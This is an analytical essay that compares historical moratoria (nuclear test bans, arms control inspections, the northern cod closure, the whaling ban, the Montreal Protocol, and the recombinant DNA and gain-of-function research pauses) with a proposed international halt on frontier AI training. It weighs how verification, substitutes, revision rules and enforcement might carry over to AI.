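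The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty has still not entered into force. All 44 states listed in the treaty must ratify it first, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China, India and North Korea. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* lists 188 signatures and 179 ratifications as of September 2026.

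Yet testing has nearly stopped. India and Pakistan broke the informal halt in 1998, and North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in September 2017. This halt is legally not much firmer than the one of 1958, but a worldwide network of stations now monitors it, even though the treaty is not in force. By 2003 monitors already had a high probability of detecting any test above one kiloton.

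Very small tests are harder to verify. In 2026 the United States accused China of conducting one at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The available seismic data are inconclusive, according to Daryl Kimball's *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026). Inspectors could examine the site, but the treaty provides for short-notice visits only once it is in force. Concern about muffled explosions, which Edward Teller and other critics raised in the late 1950s, has also returned. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports an American experiment meant to help detect such tests.

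In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary quickly denied any plan to resume testing, and eleven months later there had been no test. The Russian government blames Washington for the treaty's failure to enter into force, and the newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) describes the voluntary halt itself as in doubt.

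Self-interest has probably done more than legal status to preserve the halt in testing. Experts told Losey (2025, *Experts*) that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up with American knowledge. Bethe's panel made nearly the same argument in 1958. The United States has carried out more than half of the 2,000 or so nuclear explosions to date, so it has more to lose than any other country from a new round of testing.

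### Inspectors on missile bases, and the end of New START

In 1963 the Soviet Union refused to let inspectors onto its territory to check for nuclear tests, but it eventually accepted them for missiles. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which abolished a class of missiles, American and Soviet officers visited each other's bases and watched the missiles being destroyed. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (2019), the online copy of an official American history, covers the organisation the Pentagon created for this work.

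The START treaties applied the same approach to long-range weapons from the 1990s onwards. The last of them, New START, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year, more than twice the number Kennedy had asked for in 1963. Inspectors checked what they found at a base against data the other side had already provided, and satellites were used to monitor the rest. This was easier than detecting a hidden test, because a missile silo stays in one place and an inspector can count what is in it.

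These inspections depended on good relations. They stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never restarted, and Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without a limit on their long-range weapons for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After those six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) found no dialogue under way. Moscow had offered to keep the limits for a while, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, reports that the Kremlin said in late September that talks should have begun "yesterday".

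Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way talks on cutting arsenals because its own is much smaller, the same objection the Soviet Union raised in 1946. There has been a little progress, though. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi did not repeat the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts first, and that Chinese and American officials have been meeting quietly about the testing allegations.

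### Where AI training resembles nuclear testing

The comparison between nuclear tests and AI training runs is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. In 1958, three governments could stop almost all the world's nuclear tests by agreement. Frontier training is also concentrated among a few developers, mostly in the United States and China, and it depends on scarce chips much as a bomb depends on enriched uranium or plutonium.

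Nuclear tests and large training runs are also similar in that each is the big, expensive step in development at which designers find out what they have made. A moratorium on either leaves existing systems in place (the 1958 moratorium did not remove any warheads) but makes the next generation harder to build.

Herter's point about imperfect checks also applies to an AI halt. Some training would probably escape detection, as critics often point out. But checks that miss some runs can still be worth having, because a government deciding whether to cheat has to consider its chance of being caught and what it would lose.

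### Where the comparison breaks down

A training run produces no fallout, and a satellite that finds a data centre can't show what its chips are doing. This makes training runs hard to verify from outside, as underground tests were in 1963. Kennedy got his treaty quickly because the negotiators left underground tests out, so a treaty that covers training runs would be harder to reach as quickly. Governments that distrust each other would have to agree on inspectors in the building or some technical means of checking the chips. Khrushchev's private reason for keeping inspectors out would also apply, since a country that is behind in AI may not want its rival to know how far behind it is. A country that is ahead will want to protect its methods.

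A country would also gain more from cheating on an AI halt than from cheating on a test ban. Small secret tests in 1960 might have improved some Soviet warheads, but Bethe told Herter that the United States already had weapons of "every type in every yield", and the Soviet Union would still have had to build each new bomb from scarce material. A country that completed one forbidden training run could copy the model onto every suitable chip it owned, so an AI halt would fail after fewer undetected breaches than a test ban would have.

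An AI moratorium would also have to stop different people. Eisenhower could halt American tests by ordering his own agencies to stop, but AI development is mostly private. Companies produced 32 significant machine-learning models in 2022 and universities produced three, according to figures Ferguson cites. An American president would need legal authority over those companies and would face the lawsuits that Villasenor expects. But companies can't claim sovereignty, so a government with that authority could inspect a private data centre in its own country far more easily than a foreign weapons laboratory.

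Civilian use is a more serious difficulty. Nuclear negotiators faced a small version of this problem, because the Atomic Energy Commission and some members of Congress had high economic hopes for peaceful nuclear explosions. The 1963 treaty banned these too in the three environments it covered, since nobody could reliably tell them from weapons tests. The ban did little economic damage because there was no industry to close down. But the AI training runs that worry governments also produce the models that companies sell for coding, research and office work, so a halt would impose large, immediate losses on people who have nothing to do with weapons.

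A cap on training would also become outdated sooner than a cap on testing, since a 150-kiloton explosion is no more powerful today than it was in 1974. Negotiators could still follow the 1960 idea of basing the cap on what they can detect. If inspectors can reliably find clusters above a certain size, governments can enforce a cap at that size, even if a safety researcher would choose a somewhat different one. But governments would have to lower the cap as training methods improved, and below some size inspectors could no longer reliably find the clusters.

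### Did arms control ever pause physics?

In *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* (June 2026), Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, responds to Anthropic's suggestion of a worldwide pause in frontier AI development. Anthropic had admitted that training is "far easier to conceal than missile silos", but Hahn thinks the analogy with arms control has a more basic flaw. He argues that arms control worked by managing the deployment of weapons, through verified treaties, mutual inspections and a balance of power that gave everyone a reason to comply. Nobody paused physics research, he adds, and those arrangements took decades to build.

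He is right about START, which limited warheads and launchers but did not restrict research. The Baruch Plan did propose controls on research, but it was never adopted.

But defenders of the analogy can reasonably point to the test bans, which restricted research and development. The people who ran weapons programmes saw them that way. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs argued that only "an energetic test program in all environments" could give the United States superiority in every area of nuclear weapons technology. Weapons laboratories later warned the Senate that confining tests to underground sites would hold back their work. All of these treaties let physicists keep studying fission but limited which designs weapons developers could test. A cap on large training runs would similarly let general AI research continue while ruling out the largest experiments.

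The timing of the test bans is harder for defenders to explain. The superpowers gave up atmospheric tests when they could continue underground, and gave up underground tests after the Cold War, when most of the 2,000 explosions had already taken place. By then another test was worth much less to them than in 1961. AI companies, by contrast, still expect each large run to produce a better model, so a halt now would mean stopping while they are learning the most. The nuclear powers did that only once, for less than three years.

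## Ecological policy: cod, whales and the ozone layer

Environmental moratoria have lasted much longer than the nuclear test moratorium of 1958. Canada kept its northern cod fishery closed for almost 32 years. The International Whaling Commission has suspended commercial whaling since 1986. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, is still in force and covers virtually every country. Of these measures, only the Montreal Protocol has come close to ending the activity it targeted.

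### Canada's two-year cod closure

Northern cod live off Newfoundland and Labrador, where they supported fishing towns for centuries. By 1992 catches were dwindling and crews were alarmed at how small the fish had become. That July the federal fisheries minister, John Crosbie, closed the commercial fishery for two years. The closure put more than 20,000 people out of work, one of the largest industrial layoffs in Canadian history, according to CBC News' *End of cod moratorium touted after 32 years* (2024).

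The closure made sense as an emergency measure, since more fishing would have destroyed the remaining cod. But the government had no plan in case two years was too short. The cod did not recover on schedule, and successive governments kept the moratorium in place until 26 June 2024.

Canada sorts fish stocks into critical, cautious and healthy zones. Northern cod has been in the cautious zone since 2016 (Government of Canada, 2024), so it took 24 years to get there. Scientists concluded this only in autumn 2023, when they reviewed the framework for assessing the stock, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing for the minister. A new assessment in March 2024 confirmed it.

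The department then consulted the fishing fleets, processors, Indigenous groups, the provincial government and campaign groups. The minister weighed their views and "socio-economic factors" alongside the science, and allowed Canadian boats to catch 18,000 tonnes in 2024. By then the stock had been in the same zone for eight years, so no fixed stock size triggered the reopening. The decision was political, and all six of the province's Liberal members of parliament issued statements praising it.

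The change was also smaller than it sounded. CBC News described it as a small increase in the commercial catch, because the government had already been letting crews land some cod. There had also been a recreational season in 2023, so by the end the moratorium was in effect a small managed fishery.

The moratorium probably kept the cod stock from falling further, but its effect is hard to judge because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A generation later, the stock was still not healthy. ABC News' *Canada ends cod moratorium in Newfoundland after more than 30 years* (2024) blames the moratorium for gutting the province's economy and transforming its small communities, which is a little unfair because most of the lost jobs would have disappeared with the fish. The two-year term did some harm of its own, though, by giving people who had lost their jobs a reason to wait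 for the fishery to reopen instead of training for other work.

### The whaling moratorium and the ways around it

The International Whaling Commission runs a treaty that was meant to "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". On 23 July 1982 its members voted to stop all commercial whaling from the start of 1986. The vote was 25 to 7, with five abstentions, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*. Eight members still had whaling industries, and all except Spain voted against, so the majority was made up almost entirely of countries with no whaling to give up.

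The halt was meant to give the commission time to assess whale stocks and consider new catch limits. In 1990 the members voted to extend it, and it has stayed in place since, according to Legal Planet's *Japan Quitting the International Whaling Commission* (2018). Ending it takes a three-quarters majority, so just over a quarter of the votes can keep it in place indefinitely. Japan's 2018 proposal to lift it got 27 of 68 votes and needed 51, based on the count in Earth Island Institute's *IWC Rejects Japan's Push for Commercial Whaling*.

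Countries that wanted to keep whaling found legal ways to do so. Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission* explains that any member that objects to a decision within 90 days is exempt from it. Norway objected in 1982 and still hunts minke whales in the North Atlantic. Iceland left the commission in 1992, rejoined in 2003 with a reservation to the moratorium, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

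Japan at first objected to the whaling moratorium but withdrew its objection after "some political deals with the United States", according to IWMC, a group that supports whaling. It then used a clause in the whaling treaty that lets governments issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. This programme ended in 2019, when Japan left the treaty, according to NOAA Fisheries' *International Whaling Commission*. Japan now hunts whales commercially as a non-member.

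The other members had little to threaten these countries with. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan, Norway Fret as Whaling Ban Holds* reports that when Norway announced in 1993 that it would resume commercial whaling, fourteen members, including the United States, expressed "profound regret". Norway promised a quota and hunting dates within hours of the meeting's end.

Even so, whaling is now a tiny industry. Commercial whalers killed about 2.9 million whales in the 20th century, or 29,000 a year on average, according to Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*, which draws on the commission's figures. In 1986 whalers killed 6,718, and in 2023 all countries together reported 1,213, some of them from subsistence hunts by native peoples. The moratorium doesn't account for the whole decline, because whalers had run short of whales and by 1986 were already catching less than a quarter of the century's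 annual average.

EIA's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) estimates that Japan, Norway and Iceland have killed more than 44,000 whales since the moratorium began. But EIA, which campaigns against whaling, credits the moratorium with saving several species of great whale from extinction and letting some populations recover. That seems plausible because, although a few countries opted out, they hunted on a small enough scale for many populations to survive.

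### How the Montreal Protocol works

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from harmful sunlight. In September 1987, governments agreed to control these gases and the related halons under the Montreal Protocol.

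The Montreal Protocol restricted CFCs in stages. Under the original text, which the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reproduces, each member had to hold its consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989. It then had to cut to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998, so manufacturers knew years in advance how much they could sell.

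The unit was well chosen because it makes the limit apply to harm rather than weight. Members multiply the tonnes of each gas by its "ozone depleting potential", so a tonne of CFC-115 counts as only 0.6 of a tonne of CFC-11. A country's consumption is its production plus imports, minus exports. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to countries outside the treaty, so selling to those countries used up some of their own allowance.

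Non-members faced other penalties. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to stop importing CFCs from them, and bans on importing products that contained CFCs were to follow. Members also promised not to subsidise exports of CFC factories or equipment to non-members. A country that stayed out could make as much CFC as it liked but would lose most of its customers. Non-members that proved they were following the rules anyway were eligible for an exemption.

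The Montreal Protocol could only work if countries making up most of the market joined, so its negotiators kept it from taking effect until at least eleven ratifications covered two-thirds of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. This meant that no government had to worry about being the only one to cut.

Poorer countries got more time and, later, money. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled gases per person could delay each step by ten years. In 1991 the members set up the Multilateral Fund to pay for the switch, with a budget of $160 million for its first three years and $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts total financing at $4.5 billion across 144 countries and reports that developing countries have completely phased out CFCs.

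Manufacturers could also use other chemicals to cool refrigerators or blow foam, so an appliance maker that gave up CFCs could still sell appliances. Among the first replacements, HCFCs also damage ozone, though less than CFCs do, and HFCs are strong greenhouse gases, so members later added both to the treaty.

They could do this because the treaty allows for revision. Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years. Members can then tighten the cuts by a two-thirds vote, which binds even those who voted against. The 1987 text also required the majority to account for at least half of all consumption. A 1990 amendment replaced that condition with separate majorities of the developing countries and of the other members. The treaty permits no reservations, so a country in Norway's position would have to comply or leave and face the trade bans. In practice, members have always agreed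 without a vote. The Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty, warned in 2026 that a contested committee seat might force the treaty's first vote.

The original 50% cut became a complete phase-out of CFC production by 2010. By late 2026, members had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

### The CFC-11 that nobody had reported

By 2006 countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) showed that somebody was probably still making it.

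The evidence came from air samples taken at remote sites around the world. The concentration of CFC-11 fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, then about half as fast after that. Over the same period as the slowdown, the difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by 50%, which suggested a new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn air rich in CFC-11 also began to contain high levels of other industrial gases from eastern Asia.

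The researchers estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, although changes in atmospheric circulation might account for up to half of that. They judged that neither leaks from demolished buildings nor accidental formation in chemical plants was likely to explain so large an increase. The remaining explanation was unreported new production, in breach of the treaty.

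*A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) reports that emissions fell by 26% between 2018 and 2019, back to about their level before the increase. Other scientists traced at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern mainland China. The Chinese government had begun inspections in late 2018, before that result came out, and announced tougher enforcement. Most of the new gas had probably gone into insulating foam and will leak out for years, but Montzka's team expects only limited damage to the ozone layer if production stays down.

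This was a success, but a slow one. About five years passed between the first extra emissions and the paper that revealed them, and emissions did not return to normal until 2019. Inspectors in China found far less illegal production than the air samples implied, so a treaty that relied on inspectors and national reports might have missed most of it. By 2021 nobody had identified the source of the rest of the gas.

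The monitoring network that detected this breach is now shrinking. In September 2026, the World Meteorological Organization warned that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). In July, the Multilateral Fund had set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects on regional monitoring (Multilateral Fund, *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee*, 2026). But when members met in Kigali in November, they could not agree on terms for new stations. They still can't explain why the atmosphere contains more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, than national reports imply.

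Funding is also getting tighter. The treaty's experts estimated that the fund would need between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion for 2027 to 2029, but members agreed on $695 million, nearly half of it left over from earlier years.

The ozone layer is still recovering, although the 2026 Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026), the American weather and oceans agency, attributes the hole's size to unusual weather. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had contained as much ozone-destroying gas as it did in 2000. According to new research reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), space debris and leaks of chemicals used as industrial raw materials could delay full recovery by up to a decade.

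### Why the ozone treaty held better than the other two

The availability of substitutes probably mattered most. Trade bans and subsidies can push a company to change its product only if it has another product to make. Newfoundland's fishing crews had no other fish to catch on the same scale, and people who want whale meat have no substitute for it.

Substitutes can't fully explain the Montreal Protocol's success, because someone went back to using CFC-11 when other foam-blowing agents were available. The treaty survived because outsiders could measure the breach and the government responsible for much of it had reasons to act. The whaling commission knew a lot about Norway's hunt but couldn't act on that information because the hunt was legal.

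The rules for revising each agreement also made a large difference. A minority of members could make the temporary whaling moratorium permanent, and Japan eventually left the International Whaling Commission. The Montreal Protocol let a majority tighten its schedule, but members had accepted this when they joined and could anticipate the expert reviews. An AI treaty would need a similar process to keep its compute threshold up to date. Yudkowsky's proposed falling cap is easier to imagine under the Montreal rules than under a treaty that lets each member object to every reduction.

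### Testing the comparison with AI

Closing a fishery helps fish stocks recover simply by giving the fish time to breed. A halt on AI training does not in itself make existing models safer. It helps only if people use the time for safety research, regulation or verification, and the compute overhang may grow in the meantime.

It is also harder to tell when the problem is solved for AI than for cod. Scientists can estimate how many cod there are, even if they argue about how many are enough, but they have no agreed measure of whether a future model will be safe. Compute is a poorer unit than ozone-depleting potential because it measures the resources used to train a model rather than the harm the model might cause.

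Large training runs have partial substitutes. Developers could keep selling and improving their existing models, much as chemical companies could go on selling CFCs at the 1986 level. They could also look for ways to get more from less compute, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. But while a replacement refrigerant cools food without destroying ozone, an equally capable model trained with less compute brings back most of the risk along with the benefit, which makes this substitute a loophole for anyone worried about powerful AI.

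The narrower systems Aguirre suggests are closer to a true substitute. A model built only to predict the shapes of proteins can be very useful to a drug company without being able to run a cyberattack. Such systems would satisfy some customers, but not those who pay for a general assistant or a coding agent, because they are paying for the broad ability. So the Montreal Protocol's greatest advantage carries over only partly to AI.

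Breaches of a moratorium on training runs would be much harder to detect than breaches of the ban on CFC-11. CFC-11 lasts for decades and spreads around the world, so scientists in Hawaii could detect production in Asia without anyone's permission, whereas a training run leaves no such trace outside the data centre.

The closest equivalent for AI would be for governments to compare how many advanced chips factories produce with how many are in declared data centres. A large shortfall would justify an inspection, just as the gap between reported and measured CFC-11 led to a search for the source. But this would reveal only missing chips, and a developer could still carry out a prohibited training run on chips it had declared.

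Detecting breaches quickly also matters more for AI. The ozone layer could tolerate several years of illegal production because the damage built up gradually with each tonne, and most whale populations can survive some whaling by Norway and Japan. A large training run takes only months. If AI inspectors took as long to find a breach as atmospheric scientists did, the forbidden model might be several generations old by the time anyone acted.

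Moratoria also differ in who bears the losses. In Newfoundland it was the fishing crews and plant workers. In the whaling commission, a majority with almost nothing to lose imposed the moratorium on a few members, who then looked for ways to avoid it. An AI moratorium adopted by a vote of all countries could easily meet the same resistance, since most countries have no frontier developers and the few that do are powerful enough to ignore the result. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by making its entry into force depend on the ratifying countries' share of consumption as well as their number. An equivalent AI treaty would take effect only when the countries with most of the world's compute had ratified it, which in practice means both the United States and China.

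Trade restrictions might then work on everyone else. Members could refuse to sell advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. The threat would be strong against a country that depends on imports but weaker against one with its own chip industry, such as China. It could therefore help enforce an agreement between the two leaders but not create one.

Compensation would be expensive. The Multilateral Fund has distributed $4.5 billion over 35 years, and a single large technology company now spends several times that on data centres in one year. Negotiators also could not offer poorer countries the ten-year delay they received for CFCs. That delay was acceptable because small users did little damage, but ten extra years of AI training would let a country that was behind overtake the leaders. Countries without frontier models would have to accept the halt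 from the first day and would reasonably ask for something in return, such as guaranteed access to existing models.

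## Biology: pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research

The pauses on biology research are probably the closest precedents for a halt on AI training. Biologists have stopped experiments that had not yet harmed anyone, because they worried about what the experiments might create, and supporters of an AI halt are asking for the same kind of caution. By contrast, Canada closed its cod fishery after most of the fish had gone, and governments restricted CFCs after scientists had worked out how the gases destroy ozone.

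### The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg was working on recombinant DNA with SV40, a virus that carries tumour genes. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the hybrid DNA might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he held off on the work, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Worried colleagues took the matter to the National Academy of Sciences, whose president asked Berg for advice.

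*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria or other viruses. For experiments joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, the letter asked only that researchers think carefully first.

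The committee admitted that it was judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. It asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to appoint advisers who would oversee experiments on the hazards, find ways to keep the molecules from spreading, and write guidelines. It also wanted an international meeting early the following year. The deferral would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or had adequate ways to contain them, though at the end of the letter the committee asked only for "some resolution of the outstanding questions".

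Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine says that everyone observed the moratorium. The letter provided for no inspections, so this means only that there are no known violations. That is still fairly good evidence of compliance, because academic biologists gain little from experiments they don't publish, and publishing a forbidden one would have exposed the breach.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

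In February 1975, about 150 scientists from several countries met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* notes that companies such as Merck and General Electric also sent scientists. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that three working groups had already made a preliminary assessment of the hazards. The participants concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict rules. *Trust in Science* describes this as refining the ban and partly lifting it. The blanket deferral had lasted about seven months.

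An NIH committee turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines, which NIH issued in July 1976. The guidelines assigned each kind of experiment two containment levels, one for the laboratory and one for the bacterium.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating aerosols |
| P3 | Negative air pressure throughout the laboratory |
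| P4 | Measures such as airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
| EK2 | A weakened strain, of which about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers had verified by feeding it to animals |

NIH could amend its recombinant DNA guidelines, and within a few years researchers had enough experience to see that the dangers were minimal. They learned this mostly from experiments under containment and much less from the pause itself, but the pause gave them time to agree on rules before the technique spread.

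### Why the 1974 pause held

The field was small enough for Berg to gather several of its leading figures in one room. Cohen and Boyer, whose experiments had caused much of the alarm, signed the letter, so the people asking for restraint were giving up some of their own work. Hardly anyone who signed the 2023 letter on AI would have had to do the same.

Public money mattered at least as much. Federal, state and local legislators proposed laws on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, but none passed. The National Library of Medicine explains that scientists regulated themselves out of professional obligation and because they were used to guidance from NIH committees. NIH also funded the vast majority of the projects and could withhold its support. It had not ordered the 1974 deferral, but a biologist considering ignoring the letter would have known that NIH would probably be funding the next project.

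Commercial pressure was weak. Companies sent people to Asilomar, but none was yet selling a product made with recombinant DNA. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, the year the guidelines came out. If Berg had written his letter a few years later, investors might have fought the pause it called for.

NIH still relies on its grants to enforce the guidelines. In August 2026 it proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy for all biohazards (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). The new policy would also be a condition of NIH awards, so a private laboratory that takes no NIH money would still not be covered (NIH, 2026, table comparing the old and new rules).

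### The gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability or strengthens an existing one. Most of it is routine genetics. The controversial work makes viruses more contagious or more deadly, often to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a draft from the federal biosecurity advisory board (NSABB), narrows the concern to work likely to produce a pathogen that would spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease.

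Two teams showed that a few engineered mutations let H5N1 bird flu pass between mammals in respiratory droplets. In 2012, flu researchers voluntarily suspended some of this work. In 2014, federal laboratories had accidents with anthrax and bird flu. The accidents made officials doubt that even good laboratories were safe enough, although they did not involve gain-of-function studies.

On 17 October 2014 the U.S. government stopped new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them. It halted such work under federal contracts and asked grant holders to pause voluntarily. The U.S. government (2014) told researchers that computer modelling, work on isolated genes and most influenza surveillance could continue.

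NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected. When the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins put the number at 21 and said 10 of them had eventually received funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The head of a funding agency could grant an exemption by certifying in writing that the research was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Nearly half the projects received one, which suggests that either the pause initially covered too much research or officials were generous with exemptions.

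Some researchers continued closely related work that the pause allowed. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the two H5N1 teams, said in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that his group had used a system without live virus to identify mutations that might help bird flu adapt to mammals. It would now propose to test how those mutations affect virus replication. This is a small version of the overhang problem, because the permitted research had produced a list of experiments to run once the restriction ended.

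The government planned a 12-month pause, but it lasted 38 months. In that time, the government commissioned a risk assessment of about 1,000 pages, the National Academies held two symposia, and the advisory board finished its recommendations in 2016. NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services released a framework for reviewing gain-of-function projects before funding them (NIH, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017).

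Under the framework, a panel at the department judged each project by eight criteria. The research had to be scientifically sound, involve a pathogen that could credibly cause a future pandemic, have no safer alternative that was equally effective, and offer benefits that justified its risks. The other four criteria covered safe facilities, responsible publication, continuing oversight and ethics.

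The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called this a small step forward but saw a flaw in the test for safer alternatives. A team that asks whether one particular strain can evolve to spread between mammals will always pass, because only the dangerous experiment can answer that question with certainty. Collins himself did not think the new policy was a particularly significant change.

### Private and foreign laboratories

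The pause applied only to research that the US government funded. The NSABB working group explained that federal agencies generally had no oversight of other research unless a statute covered it, as one did for a list of especially dangerous pathogens. The government could only encourage privately funded researchers to stop, and it had no authority over research that other countries funded and conducted.

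The pause had some effect abroad through American funding. Ron Fouchier, a virologist in the Netherlands, had to put approved bird flu projects on hold and hoped to resubmit them in 2017. The working group recommended that the government find ways to oversee all such research in the United States or by US companies, regardless of who funded it. Lipsitch wanted the moratorium itself extended to privately funded research, but the 2017 framework adopted neither proposal.

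### The executive order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, President Trump issued an order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, telling agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" such as China, and in other countries with inadequate oversight. He told them to suspend the rest of the dangerous gain-of-function research they funded at least until a new policy was ready, and gave his science office 120 days to write it.

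The order covers research on any infectious agent or toxin if the work could have significant consequences for society and involves one of seven listed outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or able to infect more kinds of host. It is much broader than the 2014 pause, which named three kinds of virus. By July 2025 NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, and an official had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among the suspended awards.

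The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The White House released it on 28 July 2026, after missing a September 2025 deadline (Reason, 2025). Borderline projects can receive money after a new independent board has reviewed them. Researchers must state in writing whether the rules apply to their work, and each year the board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that say they do not. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

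Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) reports that projects NIH suspended in 2025 will stay suspended until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review. The policy set deadlines for this work between October 2026 and January 2027. In a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said the broad definitions would make it harder for the country to respond to future outbreaks.

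Privately funded research is still largely outside the rules. Trump had asked for a strategy on it within 180 days, and a legislative proposal to fill any gaps in the government's powers. Almost 15 months later, the new policy conceded that stopping all such work would take a new statute and said that a working group would explore the options. The policy does extend the conditions on federal grants, so an institution that receives federal life-science money must now also report gain-of-function work that others fund. The government can only urge companies that receive no such money to adopt similar oversight.

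### How much a stated condition helps

Berg's committee said who should do the work, what they should produce and roughly when scientists should meet to decide. As a result, the scientists at Asilomar had proposals to vote on. Canada's cod closure had no such plan, so ministers could only keep extending it.

However, setting a condition for ending a pause does not guarantee that it will end quickly. The 2014 pause was to end once the government adopted a policy for funding decisions, yet it lasted three times as long as planned. The 2025 suspension had both a condition and a deadline. In 1974, many of the researchers who had stopped their experiments were also writing the rules, so they had a strong reason to finish quickly. In 2014 and 2025, officials controlled the timetable, while researchers were hurt most by delay.

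If the people who have paused their work also write the safety rules, those rules may be weak. The biologists at Asilomar seem to have erred towards strictness, but they had no product to launch. AI companies that had to write safety protocols during a pause, as the 2023 letter proposed, would have a much stronger financial incentive to finish quickly and be lenient.

The 2014 condition was also easy to meet formally, because any policy would have satisfied it. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said he would have liked to see the framework working before the moratorium ended. For AI, a halt that ends when a regulator publishes a testing procedure would be much weaker than one that ends when models have passed the tests.

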